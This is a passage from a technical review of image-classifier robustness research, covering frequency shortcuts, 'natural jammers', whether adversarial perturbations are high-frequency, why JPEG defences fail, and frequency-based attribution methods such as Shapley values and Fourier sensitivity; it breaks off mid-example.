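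On full ImageNet, only one class, "window screen", passed the strictest test for a shortcut, which required the network to recognise more than 90 percent of the filtered images. A ResNet-18 recognised 66 percent of the window screens in full photographs but 94 percent after the filter had removed about 95 percent of the frequencies. A window screen is a fine mesh, often with a whole scene behind it, so the filter may have helped by removing the scene. The study counted a class as having a shortcut if the network recognised enough of its filtered images, even if the filter also affected other classes, so the weaker cases are hard to interpret.

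Classes with shortcuts did better than other classes on newly collected photographs and on images with noise or blur, but worse on paintings, cartoons and toys, where the usual textures are missing. They also held up better under a one-step attack at 4/255, and Wang and colleagues suggest that simple shortcut patterns are robust to adversarial perturbations. The attack result may only mean that shortcut classes are easy, since the network was also more accurate on them before the attack, and a one-step attack is weak. Still, it counts against treating frequency shortcuts and non-robust features as the same thing.

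### Natural jammers

Most of this work assumes that patterns people overlook help a network on ordinary images, but they might also mislead it. Haohan Wang and colleagues noticed something like this in object detection, where a network finds and names the objects in a picture. Removing high frequencies lowered the network's overall score from 35.6 to 27.5 percent, but it improved the detection of some objects in 1,684 images, for no reason that people could see.

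Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Jammers*, studied this systematically with pairs of ImageNet models. Each pair consists of a standard model and an adversarially trained one, and the researchers sort the 50,000 validation images by which of the two is right. For a ResNet-50 and a version adversarially trained at an L2 budget of 1, the split was:

| Set | Standard model | Adversarially trained model | Images | Share |
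|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Right | Right | 33,071 | 66.1% |
| Spurious | Right | Wrong | 5,002 | 10.0% |
| Jammed | Wrong | Right | 2,140 | 4.3% |
| Uninformative | Wrong | Wrong | 9,787 | 19.6% |

On their interpretation, the standard model classifies spurious images correctly only because of non-robust features, which also cause it to misclassify jammed images. The adversarially trained model makes little use of these features, so it misclassifies the spurious images and classifies the jammed ones correctly. Across 17 adversarially trained models, 3.1 to 5.3 percent of the images were jammed and 7.6 to 21.0 percent were spurious. Larger training budgets mainly enlarged the spurious set.

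The researchers then passed the images through low-pass filters and tested the standard model again. Its accuracy on the spurious set fell from 100 to 23.7 percent at a filter radius of 30, which keeps about 6 percent of the frequencies. At a radius of 50, which keeps about 16 percent, its accuracy rose from 0 to 31.8 percent on the jammed set and fell to 85.1 percent on the common set.

The way the images were selected guarantees the direction of both effects. The standard model classifies every spurious image correctly and every jammed image incorrectly, so changing the images can only lower its accuracy on the spurious ones and raise it on the jammed ones. The size of the effects is more informative: recovering almost a third of the jammed images is a lot for a problem with 1,000 classes, and it shows that the model could often get the right answer from what remained after filtering. Filtering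 would still lower accuracy overall. At a radius of 50, it corrected the model's answers on about 680 jammed images but made the model misclassify about 4,900 common ones.

Zooming in on the centre of the image had similar effects. Accuracy rose on the jammed set, fell on the spurious set and dropped to 79.9 percent on the common set at the strongest zoom. Zhang and colleagues suggest that many of the misleading patterns lie near the edges of the picture. The recovery did not depend on how they resized the images, since it appeared with six different resizing methods and also when they painted over a 2 percent border without any zoom.

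To see whether the high frequencies of a jammed image are misleading in themselves, they grafted them onto other images. If x_j is a jammed image, x_c a common one, F the Fourier transform and M a mask that keeps frequencies within a radius of 50, the hybrid is

x_hybrid = F⁻¹( M · F(x_c) + (1 − M) · F(x_j) ).

The hybrid has the broad shapes of the common image and the fine detail of the jammed one. The standard model gave it the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17 percent of random pairs. When the researchers split a jammed image and recombined its own pieces, the model gave the wrong label again 99.9 percent of the time, so the procedure itself does no damage.

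The paper concludes that high-frequency patterns mislead the model only when they line up with the broad shapes of their own image, an effect it calls spectral-spatial locking. The test rules out a pattern that would mislead the model in any picture, but it is weaker evidence that jammed images are special. Edges in a photograph consist of high and low frequencies in matching positions, so grafting probably disrupts helpful detail as much as misleading detail. The common images were also difficult targets, because the model can usually classify them correctly from their low frequencies alone. Grafting the fine detail of correctly classified images in the same way would show whether right labels carry over more often than wrong ones.

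In the last experiment, the researchers cropped 2 percent from the edges of every image, enlarged the rest to the original size and sorted the images again. Of the 2,140 jammed images, 738 were no longer jammed, while 873 others became jammed. Larger crops replaced more of the jammed images, but the total stayed at roughly 2,300. Zhang's group call this the substitution paradox, because each case of jamming is easy to undo but the total hardly changes. They infer that jamming is a property of the relation between model and data rather than a defect of particular images.

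### How much of this is ordinary disagreement?

Any two models disagree about some images, even if neither has had adversarial training. In *No One Representation to Rule Them All*, Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk (2021) counted the images that only one of two models classifies correctly. They found such images even when the models were ResNet-50s that differed only in their random starting weights, and found more when the training methods were less alike. A jammed set would therefore exist even if non-robust features never misled a model.

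Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, provide figures for estimating its size. They trained variants of a ResNet-18 with different starting weights, optimisers and other settings, and measured error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Two models agree on an image here if both are right or both are wrong. The models were about 69 percent accurate, so the expected agreement if they were independent is 0.69² + 0.31² ≈ 0.57. With a κ of about 0.7, the observed agreement is about 0.87. The models therefore disagree on roughly 13 percent of the images, and each is right on about 6.4 percent that the other gets wrong.

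For the ResNet-18 pair with the same L2 budget of 1, Zhang and colleagues report a jammed set of 4.9 percent. Two standard models would produce a larger jammed set than this pair of one standard and one adversarially trained model. The comparison is slightly unfair to their study, because the adversarially trained model is less accurate and so less likely to be right when the standard model is wrong. Error consistency corrects for accuracy, and their counts imply a κ of about 0.62 for this pair. This suggests that adversarial training makes the two models disagree only somewhat more than ordinary retraining would. The spurious set, at 12.3 percent, is nearly twice the 6.4 percent that retraining alone would give, though part of the excess reflects the adversarially trained model's lower accuracy.

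Ordinary disagreement would also explain the substitution paradox. If many images lie close to the boundary between two classes for one model or the other, a slight crop would push some of them across in each direction. This would change which images are in the jammed set, but its size would stay about the same as long as both models kept their overall accuracy. The low overlap between jammed sets from different architectures, usually below 15 percent, also fits this account. So does the standard model's average confidence of 52 percent in its wrong answers on jammed images and 66 percent in its right answers on spurious ones.

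The contents of the pictures may matter too. Meding and colleagues cite an estimate that about 6 percent of ImageNet validation images have wrong labels, and note that many others show several objects. In their experiment with human observers, networks averaged 64 percent accuracy on images with a clear main category and 37 percent on those without one. If a photograph labelled "dog" also shows a chair at the edge, a model that answers "chair" is responding to an object that people can see. Zooming in would remove the chair and correct the answer, as it does for many jammed images.

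These points do not explain away the recovery under low-pass filtering, but the study lacks a comparison needed to interpret it. One could take two standard models, collect the images that only the second classifies correctly, and low-pass filter them. If the first model then recovers about a third of them, recovery at that rate would be typical of borderline images in general. If it recovers far fewer, the difference would measure how often fine detail misleads a standard model on unaltered photographs.

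## Are adversarial perturbations high-frequency?

Fine detail can change how a network classifies an ordinary photograph, but this doesn't show that adversarial attacks mainly exploit fine detail. Researchers have tested whether they do by measuring the spectra of perturbations, restricting attacks to chosen frequencies, and trying to protect networks by removing high frequencies from their inputs. The results differ between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and some of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in how studies measure a spectrum.

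### Why attackers might favour fine detail

A change of a given length uses the same amount of the L2 budget at any frequency, by Parseval's theorem, but it is larger relative to the image's own content at high frequencies, where photographs have little energy. Suppose an image has a length of 100 and an energy (squared length) of 10,000, with 99 percent of that energy at low frequencies. The low-frequency part has a length of √9,900 ≈ 99.5, and the high-frequency part has a length of √100 = 10. A perturbation of length 5 is then about 5 percent of the length of the low-frequency part but 50 percent of the length of the high-frequency part.

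The contrast is smaller for the usual budget on CIFAR-10. If the frequencies beyond a radius of 12 account for 12 percent of an image's variation, as the 1/f² rule implies, an L2 budget of 0.5 is about 5 percent as large as the low-frequency part and 13 percent as large as the high-frequency part.

A large relative change matters only if the network responds to it. In the earlier example with two measurements, the best classifier gave more weight to the measurement that varied less, because even small differences in it were informative. If faint detail reliably predicts the label, a standard network may likewise learn to amplify it, and would then also amplify an attacker's changes to that detail.

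### Heat maps and spectra

Yin and colleagues measured sensitivity to each frequency with a Fourier heat map. They take a single wave U of length 1 at frequency (i, j) and add it to an image X:

X̃ = X + r · v · U,

where v is the strength of the wave and r is +1 or −1 at random. They do this for many images, record the network's error rate, and colour the point (i, j) on the map accordingly. Repeating this for every frequency fills in the map, with the lowest frequencies at the centre.

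On CIFAR-10, the waves had a strength of 4, at least eight times the usual L2 budget. The standard network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. An adversarially trained network and one trained on noisy images did far better than the standard network at high frequencies, but slightly worse at the very lowest. A standard ImageNet network was also vulnerable at nearly all frequencies. Some single waves of strength 24 reduced its accuracy to below 10 percent, although people could still recognise the objects.

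A heat map shows the average response to a fixed pattern, but an attacker adapts the pattern to each image. Yin's group therefore also ran PGD on the CIFAR-10 test images and averaged the spectra of the successful perturbations. Their energy was spread almost evenly over all frequencies for the standard network but concentrated at low frequencies for the adversarially trained one, much as it is in photographs.

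A perturbation with its energy spread evenly across frequencies is high-frequency compared with a photograph, but so is random pixel noise. Both have most of their energy in fine detail because there are more high frequencies than low ones. In a 32-by-32 image, only about 20 percent of the frequencies lie within a radius of 8 from zero frequency, so an evenly spread perturbation has about 80 percent of its energy outside that radius.

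Some other measurements are hard to interpret because they are relative to the image's own spectrum. Zifan Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images in several ways and divided the change in each cosine coefficient by the coefficient's original value. The largest relative changes were at middle and high frequencies. But if image energy falls as 1/f², the typical coefficient falls as 1/f, and a perturbation with a flat spectrum would produce a relative change four times as large at frequency 12 as at frequency 3. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) also measures changes as percentages of the image's spectrum.

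Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, instead added up the energy of ImageNet perturbations over all directions at each frequency, and found that the totals rose towards high frequencies. Totals for random noise would also rise, because there are more waves to add up at each higher frequency. Neither result by itself shows that attacks favour fine detail more than random noise does.

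Filtering adversarial examples gives more direct evidence. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, attacked CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at 8/255 and passed the resulting images through low-pass filters. When only the lowest frequencies remained, standard convolutional networks were about equally accurate on adversarial and ordinary images. As the filter let through higher frequencies, accuracy on adversarial images rose to around 40 percent and then fell to zero, while accuracy on ordinary images kept rising. Most of the harm therefore came from middle and high frequencies. For adversarially trained networks and vision transformers, the accuracy gap appeared at lower frequencies.

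### Attacks that use only low frequencies

An attacker who is free to use any frequency may use high ones without needing them. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018), in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, allowed an attack on ImageNet images to change only the lowest cosine frequencies. The attack looks for the smallest perturbation that works, so its average squared size shows how much harder the restriction makes the task:

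| Share of frequencies kept along each axis | Numbers the attacker can vary | Attack success | Mean squared change per number |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 150,528 | 100% | 0.000028 |
| 1/8 | 2,352 | 100% | 0.000069 |
| 1/16 | 588 | 95.5% | 0.000161 |
| 1/32 | 147 | 56.0% | 0.000156 |

When the attack could change only the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies, it still always succeeded. The squared change was 2.5 times as large, so the perturbation was about 1.6 times as long. If the network were linear and equally sensitive to every frequency, the perturbation would have had to be √64 = 8 times as long. Under this linear approximation, the lowest 1/64 of the frequencies accounts for about 40 percent of the network's squared gradient, so the network was far more sensitive to an average low frequency than to an average high one.

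*On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* (Sharma, Ding and Brubaker, 2019) tested whether low-frequency attacks do well only because the attacker has fewer options to search. It compared attacks limited to equal numbers of low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, using 1,000 ImageNet images and the leading defences from a 2017 competition. The low-frequency attack always did best.

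The low-frequency attack did better than an unrestricted attack against the defended networks, which were roughly as vulnerable to it as undefended ones. The winning defence passed images through a trained denoiser before an adversarially trained network classified them, but the denoiser gave no extra protection against it. Restricting the attack to low frequencies did not help against undefended networks, however. Sharma's group conclude that the defences had mainly reduced vulnerability at the other frequencies.

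The result did not carry over to CIFAR-10. An unrestricted attack at 8/255 had a success rate of 54.6 percent against an adversarially trained network that misclassified 12.9 percent of ordinary images. Restricting the attack to the lowest 8 by 8 frequencies reduced its success rate to 37.0 percent, and restricting it to the lowest 4 by 4 reduced the rate to 26.5 percent.

Low-frequency perturbations can also be easier to see. At the competition's budget of 16/255, people can notice them, though they still recognise the objects. A low-frequency attack may therefore stay within an L-infinity budget without being imperceptible, as the budget is meant to ensure. Maiya and colleagues, who used a smaller budget of 4/255 on ImageNet, report that people cannot see low-frequency perturbations on the larger datasets.

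The attack method also affects the perturbation's spectrum. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) describes an attack that alters an image through the decoder of an image-generating model rather than adjusting pixels directly. The decoder produces smooth changes, so the perturbations are concentrated at the lowest frequencies, and they transfer well between architectures.

### Why compression fails as a defence

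JPEG compression stores fine detail less precisely than broad shapes, so if adversarial perturbations were mainly high-frequency, compressing every image before classification should remove most of the harm. Early tests were encouraging. *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images* (Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy, 2016) found that compression often reversed the effect of small one-step perturbations, though not of larger ones. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues, 2017) found that even slight compression of CIFAR-10 images greatly reduced the success of the DeepFool attack. DeepFool stops at the smallest perturbation it can find, and a perturbation that only just succeeds is easy to undo.

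In these tests, the attacker did not account for the compression. Doing so is hard because JPEG rounds its coefficients, and rounding gives no useful gradient. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) compressed the image when computing the network's output, but computed the gradient as though compression had left the image unchanged. The compressed image is close to the original, so this approximate gradient is good enough to guide the attack. The low-frequency perturbations from Guo's group got past JPEG even when the attacker knew neither the network nor the defence.

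Yin's group argue that any defence based on removing high frequencies should fail. In their heat maps, the standard network was vulnerable at every frequency except perhaps the very lowest, so an attacker could still perturb the frequencies that remain.

### Differences between datasets

Filtering the input has a further weakness as a test. Researchers can remove the high frequencies of an image and see whether the network recovers, but they can't do the same with the low frequencies, because the network needs those to recognise the object. Maiya's group avoided this by filtering the attack and leaving the image alone. Each step of their method, a variant of PGD, is

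α · sign( D⁻¹( M ⊙ D(∇L) ) ),

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss, D the discrete cosine transform and α the step size. The mask M keeps the coefficients at the chosen frequencies and sets the rest to zero. The attacker transforms the gradient, applies the mask, transforms the result back and takes a step in that direction. Taking the sign puts some energy back into the forbidden frequencies, so the restriction is only approximate. The version for L2 budgets has no sign and no such leak.

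Maiya's group divided the spectrum into 64 frequencies and attacked a ResNet-18 at each one. On CIFAR-10, a standard network was more vulnerable to high-frequency attacks, and an adversarially trained one to low-frequency attacks. This reversal did not occur on ImageNet or TinyImageNet, where unrestricted attacks on standard networks already worked mainly at low and middle frequencies, and adversarial training made the networks more robust across the whole spectrum. The spectra looked similar with another architecture, with L2 attacks and with downsized ImageNet images. The group conclude that the frequency content of adversarial examples depends on the dataset, and the retitled version of the paper, *Unifying the Harmonic Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Robustness*, keeps this conclusion.

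They also trained networks on images with randomly missing frequencies and tested them on complete images. Dropping 90 percent of the lowest quarter of the frequencies reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 10 on TinyImageNet and 35 on ImageNet. This suggests that the ImageNet network depended on low frequencies much more than the CIFAR-10 network did. It does not mean that a CIFAR-10 network can do without them altogether, because the selection was random and each low frequency probably still appeared in about a tenth of the training images.

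Liangqi Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness*, attacked an ImageNet network within ring-shaped bands of the spectrum. The network was 73.2 percent accurate without an attack. The middle column gives the approximate share of all frequencies that fall in each band:

| Radius of the band | Share of frequencies | Accuracy under attack |
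|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 1.4% | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 45–60 | 9.9% | 5.1% |
| 75–90 | 15.5% | 3.0% |
| 90–105 | 18.3% | 3.9% |
| Above 120 | 13.5% | 16.6% |

The attack succeeded in every band. It was least successful in the lowest and highest bands, but the lowest has only about a thirteenth as many frequencies as the band from 90 to 105. These attacks also used the sign, so some of their energy leaked into other bands. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that an attacker on ImageNet needs fine detail.

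In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Binxiao Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) propose that an attack perturbs whichever frequencies a particular network is sensitive to, which could explain why results differ between datasets. They filtered PGD perturbations by frequency and added the results to ordinary images. The high-frequency part of a perturbation did more harm than an equally wide low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

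CIFAR-100 images are the same size as CIFAR-10 images, so image size cannot be the whole explanation. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, which may change which features a network needs, but the experiment did not test this. Changing only the network also changed the perturbations' spectrum. When Huang's group trained a network on low-pass filtered images, the perturbations made for it fell mostly within the frequencies the filter had kept. The dataset therefore seems to matter because it influences what the network learns to use.

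### What adversarial training changes

Adversarial training makes networks depend less on high frequencies. Huang's group tested ResNet-18 networks on ordinary images after a low-pass filter had removed three quarters of the frequencies:

| Dataset | Training | Accuracy, all frequencies | Accuracy, lowest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Standard | 94.4% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 82.0% | 78.6% |
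| CIFAR-100 | Standard | 75.0% | 45.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Adversarial | 54.2% | 50.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Standard | 60.5% | 18.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | Adversarial | 46.6% | 32.2% |

The adversarially trained networks were less accurate on complete images but more accurate on filtered ones, and on the two CIFAR datasets filtering reduced their accuracy very little. Maiya's group object to calling this a shift from high to low frequencies, because perturbations for their standard ImageNet network were already in the lower part of the spectrum. Adversarial training concentrated them further, so the change was in the same direction but from a different starting point.

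In *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness* (2020), Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar found a similar pattern without using frequencies. They approximated each image by a limited number of simple components, starting with the strongest. An adversarially trained ImageNet network was over 20 percentage points more accurate than a standard one on some of the roughest approximations. The standard network gained much of its accuracy from components that barely change how the image looks to people.

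However, relying on low frequencies does not make a network robust. Huang's group trained a CIFAR-10 network on low-pass images. It classified 92.0 percent of ordinary images correctly but only 0.05 percent under PGD at 8/255, compared with 51.7 percent for the adversarially trained network. Liangqi Zhang's group found that such training can even make a network more vulnerable. When they attacked only frequencies below a radius of 15, an ImageNet network trained on just those frequencies had 0.3 percent accuracy, while the standard network had 17.5 percent. Shao and colleagues got only modest gains from steering networks towards low frequencies.

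The spectrum of a perturbation can also be a misleading sign of robustness. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* tested a simple classifier that uses the internal activations of a diffusion model. Adversarial perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency energy, like those against an adversarially trained network, but it withstood only small perturbation budgets.

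Maiya's group varied the frequencies in adversarial training itself. Each training perturbation was a mixture,

δ = λ · α · sign(∇L_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(∇L_high),

where the two gradients contain only the lower or only the upper half of the frequencies, and λ sets the balance. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a larger λ generally gave more robustness and less accuracy on ordinary images. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply, as one would expect if high frequencies matter more there. ImageNet robustness also fell sharply at λ = 0.9, probably because training then neglected the middle frequencies. The familiar conflict between accuracy and robustness therefore depends partly on which frequencies the training perturbations use.

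Kejia Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias*, argue that adversarially trained networks rely too heavily on low frequencies and ignore useful fine detail. They added a module that separates the high-frequency part of a network's early activations, processes it with a small convolutional network and puts it back. They also added a loss term that penalises the network for relying too little on that part. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 rose from 51.7 to 53.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and from 27.9 to 30.3 percent on CIFAR-100, and accuracy on ordinary images rose by nearly one point on both.

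The gains are small, and the extra layers may account for some of them. But if high frequencies were useful only in ways that an attacker can reverse, restoring them should have made the networks less robust.

### Noise, blur and fog

The shift towards low frequencies has a cost under ordinary changes in image quality. Yin's group tested CIFAR-10 networks on images with different kinds of damage:

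| Training | Speckle noise | Gaussian blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.4% | 72.7% | 90.0% | 82.3% |
| With random noise | 91.7% | 79.1% | 71.9% | 57.0% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 82.1% | 72.6% | 77.0% |
| With a low-pass filter | 75.0% | 89.3% | 81.9% | 69.2% |
| AutoAugment | 81.3% | 88.4% | 94.6% | 95.3% |

Noise and blur mainly change an image's high frequencies, while fog and reduced contrast mainly change the low ones. The three methods that steer a network towards low frequencies all improved accuracy on noise and blur but reduced it on fog and low contrast. Across all the corruptions tested, their gains tended to be larger when more of the corruption was at high frequencies. AutoAugment, which trains on a varied mixture of image transformations, improved accuracy on all four, but its heat map still showed some frequencies at which it did worse than standard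 training.

Frequency does not seem to be the whole explanation, because training on low-frequency noise made a network less accurate in fog. Yin's group trained a network on "fog noise", random noise with the same average energy at each frequency as the fog in their test images. Accuracy fell from 96.1 to 90.9 percent in the lightest fog and from 74.3 to 46.3 percent in the thickest. The researchers suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies but cannot easily ignore low ones, because they contain so much of the picture. Another possible reason is that the noise matched the fog's energy at each frequency but not how its waves line up, which is part of what makes fog look different from random blotches.

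Maiya's group present their results as a correction to this finding, because networks they adversarially trained on low-frequency perturbations resisted attacks at the same frequencies. The two findings are compatible, because the fog-noise network also became more robust to single low-frequency waves but failed to learn to recognise objects in fog.

### Where "non-robust" and "high-frequency" part ways

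The two labels overlap most for standard networks on CIFAR-10, where high-frequency attacks are especially effective and adversarial training makes networks rely much less on fine detail. The overlap is much weaker on ImageNet, where attacks succeed in every frequency range.

Frequency and robustness are also different properties. Frequency describes how quickly a pattern varies across an image, while robustness depends on how much the pattern differs between classes compared with the attacker's budget. Suppose pictures of ships are on average 4/255 brighter than pictures of trucks. Average brightness is the lowest possible frequency, but an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can reverse this difference by darkening or brightening every pixel. Narrow light and dark stripes are high-frequency, but if they differ by half the brightness range, the same attacker can barely weaken them. Faint patterns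 are fragile at any frequency, and fine detail tends to be fragile because most of it is faint.

These experiments show which frequencies an attacker can use, but not whether perturbations at those frequencies contain useful features. A low-frequency perturbation could succeed by exploiting a quirk of one network, like the bugs Nakkiran constructed. One could test this by repeating the 2019 experiment on mislabelled images with perturbations limited to a single band. If a network trained on low-frequency perturbations with deterministic targets classified ordinary photographs well, that would show that low frequencies contain useful non-robust features too.

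## Which methods show what frequencies a model relies on?

The spectrum of a perturbation shows which frequencies an attacker can use against a model, but it is only indirect evidence of which frequencies the model uses to classify an ordinary photograph. Attribution methods address that question by scoring how much each part of an input contributed to the output. Most score pixels, but some score frequencies.

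A score of this kind can mean two different things. Suppose a model computes its score for "cat" as

0.5 × (strength of a low-frequency pattern) + 2 × (strength of a high-frequency pattern),

and that in one photograph the strengths are 10 and 1. The score is then 5 + 2 = 7. The model is four times as sensitive to the high-frequency pattern, because a small change in that pattern moves the score four times as far. But the low-frequency pattern supplies 5 of the 7 points, so the model relies on it more. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) points out that the two quantities don't even have the same units. Sensitivity is output per unit of input, while a contribution is an amount of output. Sensitivity matters most to an attacker, and reliance to someone who wants to know why the model answered "cat".

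### Removing one band at a time

The most direct method is to delete part of the spectrum and see what happens to the output. Zifan Wang's group proposed a version called Occluded Frequency in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*. They take the network's score for a class, f_c(x), set every cosine coefficient at one frequency to zero, turn the result back into an image, and compute the score again. The attribution for frequency i is the difference,

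Oᵢ = f_c(x) − f_c( D⁻¹(Hᵢ) ),

where D⁻¹ is the inverse cosine transform and Hᵢ is the spectrum of x without frequency i. For the model above, this gives 5 for the low-frequency pattern and 2 for the high-frequency one, which is a measure of reliance.

The group compared a standard ResNet-50 with adversarially trained ones on CIFAR-10. The lowest frequency had the highest score in every network. The standard network also had sizeable scores at middle and high frequencies, but the adversarially trained networks' scores there were close to zero. They chose removal over gradients because tiny changes to an image can produce contradictory gradient-based explanations, and they found removal more consistent. They did not test whether the scores were accurate.

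The same pattern appeared in robustified images and their non-robust counterparts, made with the method of Ilyas and colleagues. Altering a starting image to match the activations of an adversarially trained network changed mostly its low frequencies, while matching those of a standard network changed mostly its middle frequencies.

Deleting frequency bands one at a time can miss their combined effect. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that removing pixels one at a time explains each pixel in isolation, but not the effect of removing many together. The problem may be worse for frequencies, because different parts of the spectrum can each be enough to identify an object. If a network can recognise a cat from either the low or the high frequencies, deleting only one band changes nothing, so both bands score zero even though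 the network needs one of them.

### Sharing the credit between bands

Shapley values deal with this problem by averaging over all the combinations in which a band could be present. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. Here the members are M frequency bands, and v(S) is the model's output when the image contains only the bands in the set S. The Shapley value of band i is

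φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all sets S of the other bands and |S| is the number of bands in S. With two bands, this reduces to

φ_low = ½ [ v(low) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(both) − v(high) ].

Suppose the model gives the correct class a probability of 0.1 with neither band, 0.7 with only the low one, 0.5 with only the high one and 0.9 with both. Then

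φ_low = ½ (0.7 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.5
φ_high = ½ (0.5 − 0.1) + ½ (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.3.

The two Shapley values add up to 0.8, the whole gain from 0.1 to 0.9. Deleting one band at a time would give 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to only 0.6 because either band can supply the remaining 0.2. If either band alone were enough for a probability of 0.9, deletion would give zero for both, but their Shapley values would be 0.4 each.

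When a frequency band is removed, something has to replace it, and the choice of replacement can affect the result. De Mijolla, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Human-interpretable model explainability on high-dimensional data*, used the same frequencies from other images. On CIFAR-10, they found that a standard network used high frequencies, while an adversarially trained one used almost only low ones. In one example, a perturbation of 8/255 made the standard network classify a horse as a ship, and the Shapley values attributed the mistake to the high frequencies. Results on ImageNet were similar. They did not test the Shapley values for frequencies against a known answer, but they did test the general approach on a simple program they wrote to classify shapes by the number of white pixels in the top half of the picture. The Shapley values correctly identified vertical position and size as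 the features that mattered.

Chen, Ren and Yan (2022), in *Rethinking and Improving Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, scored each frequency component separately. There were far too many combinations to try, so they added the components in randomly sampled orders and averaged the results. They set missing frequencies to zero and always kept the average brightness. For a standard ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, low frequencies had clearly positive values on ordinary images, and high frequencies averaged nearly zero. On adversarial examples, the high-frequency values became clearly negative, meaning that these frequencies pushed the network away from the correct class. In an adversarially trained network, low frequencies stayed positive and high frequencies stayed near zero on both kinds of image.

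The paper is inconsistent about what the first result means. It concludes that the standard network barely uses high frequencies, but then describes their effect on ordinary images as remarkably positive and suggests that adversarial training gives up useful information. The average can't show which reading is right, because positive and negative values cancel. At every frequency, at least a tenth of the components had a substantial positive value and at least another tenth had a substantial negative one. The helpful components also differed between images. They were mostly low-frequency for a picture of a goldfish, showing its body, and mostly high-frequency for a shark, showing its outline.

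However, in classes where high frequencies had larger effects on the standard network, regardless of sign, the adversarially trained network was less accurate under attack. The correlation was −0.88, though over only ten classes. This suggests that the standard network does respond to fine detail in ordinary images, sometimes helpfully and sometimes not.

To check the scores, Chen, Ren and Yan split each adversarial perturbation into the frequency components that had positive scores in the original image and those that had negative scores. The positive-score components alone caused almost as many errors as the whole perturbation, and far more than the negative-score components. The scores therefore predict which frequency components of an attack cause errors, although the two parts may also have differed in energy.

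Sampling is unnecessary with a few broad bands. *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2024) evaluates every combination of bands (16 for four bands) and measures how much each band raises the average log-probability of the correct class. The paper calls the low bands robust features and the high bands non-robust ones because many kinds of perturbation are larger, relative to the image, at high frequencies. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it makes the link between frequency and robustness an assumption of the method. The scores can show that a model uses fine detail, but not that an attacker could reverse what that detail contributes.

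### Taking the gradient by frequency

Shapley values require many runs of the network for each image. Fourier sensitivity needs only one gradient. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023), in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models*, compute the ordinary gradient of the loss for each pixel and take its Fourier transform:

∇_X L = F( ∇ₓ L ).

Here x is the image as pixels, X is the same image as frequency coefficients, and F is the Fourier transform, scaled so that it preserves length.

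The chain rule explains why this works. Every pixel is a weighted sum of waves. If the strength of one wave rises by a tiny amount h, each pixel changes by h times the value of the wave at that pixel. The loss therefore changes by

h × Σₙ (gradient at pixel n) × (value of the wave at pixel n).

The Fourier transform measures how much of a wave an image contains by multiplying the image by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adding up the products. The sum above does the same with the gradient in place of the image, so the transformed gradient gives the effect of changing each wave. This also holds for any transform that only rotates the axes, including the cosine transform and suitable wavelet transforms.

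The researchers then square the coefficients and add them up in rings around zero frequency. The sensitivity at radius k is the ring's share of the total,

P_k = Σ_{r(u,v)=k} |F(u,v)|² / Σ_{r(u,v)≥1} |F(u,v)|²,

where F(u,v) is the coefficient of the transformed gradient at position (u, v), and r(u,v) is that position's distance from zero frequency. They average this over 1,000 images.

Standard networks were most sensitive to high frequencies on CIFAR-10, to low frequencies on SVHN (house numbers), and to a wide range on ImageNet, with a peak in the middle. Adversarially trained networks were most sensitive to low frequencies on all three datasets. The spectra of adversarial perturbations closely followed these profiles. This match is partly by construction, because PGD follows the gradient, but it supports the idea that an attack uses whichever frequencies the particular network responds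 to.

As a separate check, the researchers added single waves to the images, much as in a Fourier heat map. The standard CIFAR-10 network made the most errors on medium- to high-frequency waves, and the SVHN network on low- to medium-frequency waves. These results were consistent with the networks' sensitivities.

The profile has limitations even as a measure of sensitivity. As with the totals that Shao and colleagues measured, outer rings contain more coefficients, so an evenly spread gradient would look biased towards fine detail. P_k is also a share of the total, so it can't show that one network reacts less than another overall. Comparing the shapes of two networks' profiles avoids the first problem but not the second.

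A larger difficulty is that a gradient can be zero for something the model relies on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) gives the example

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x).

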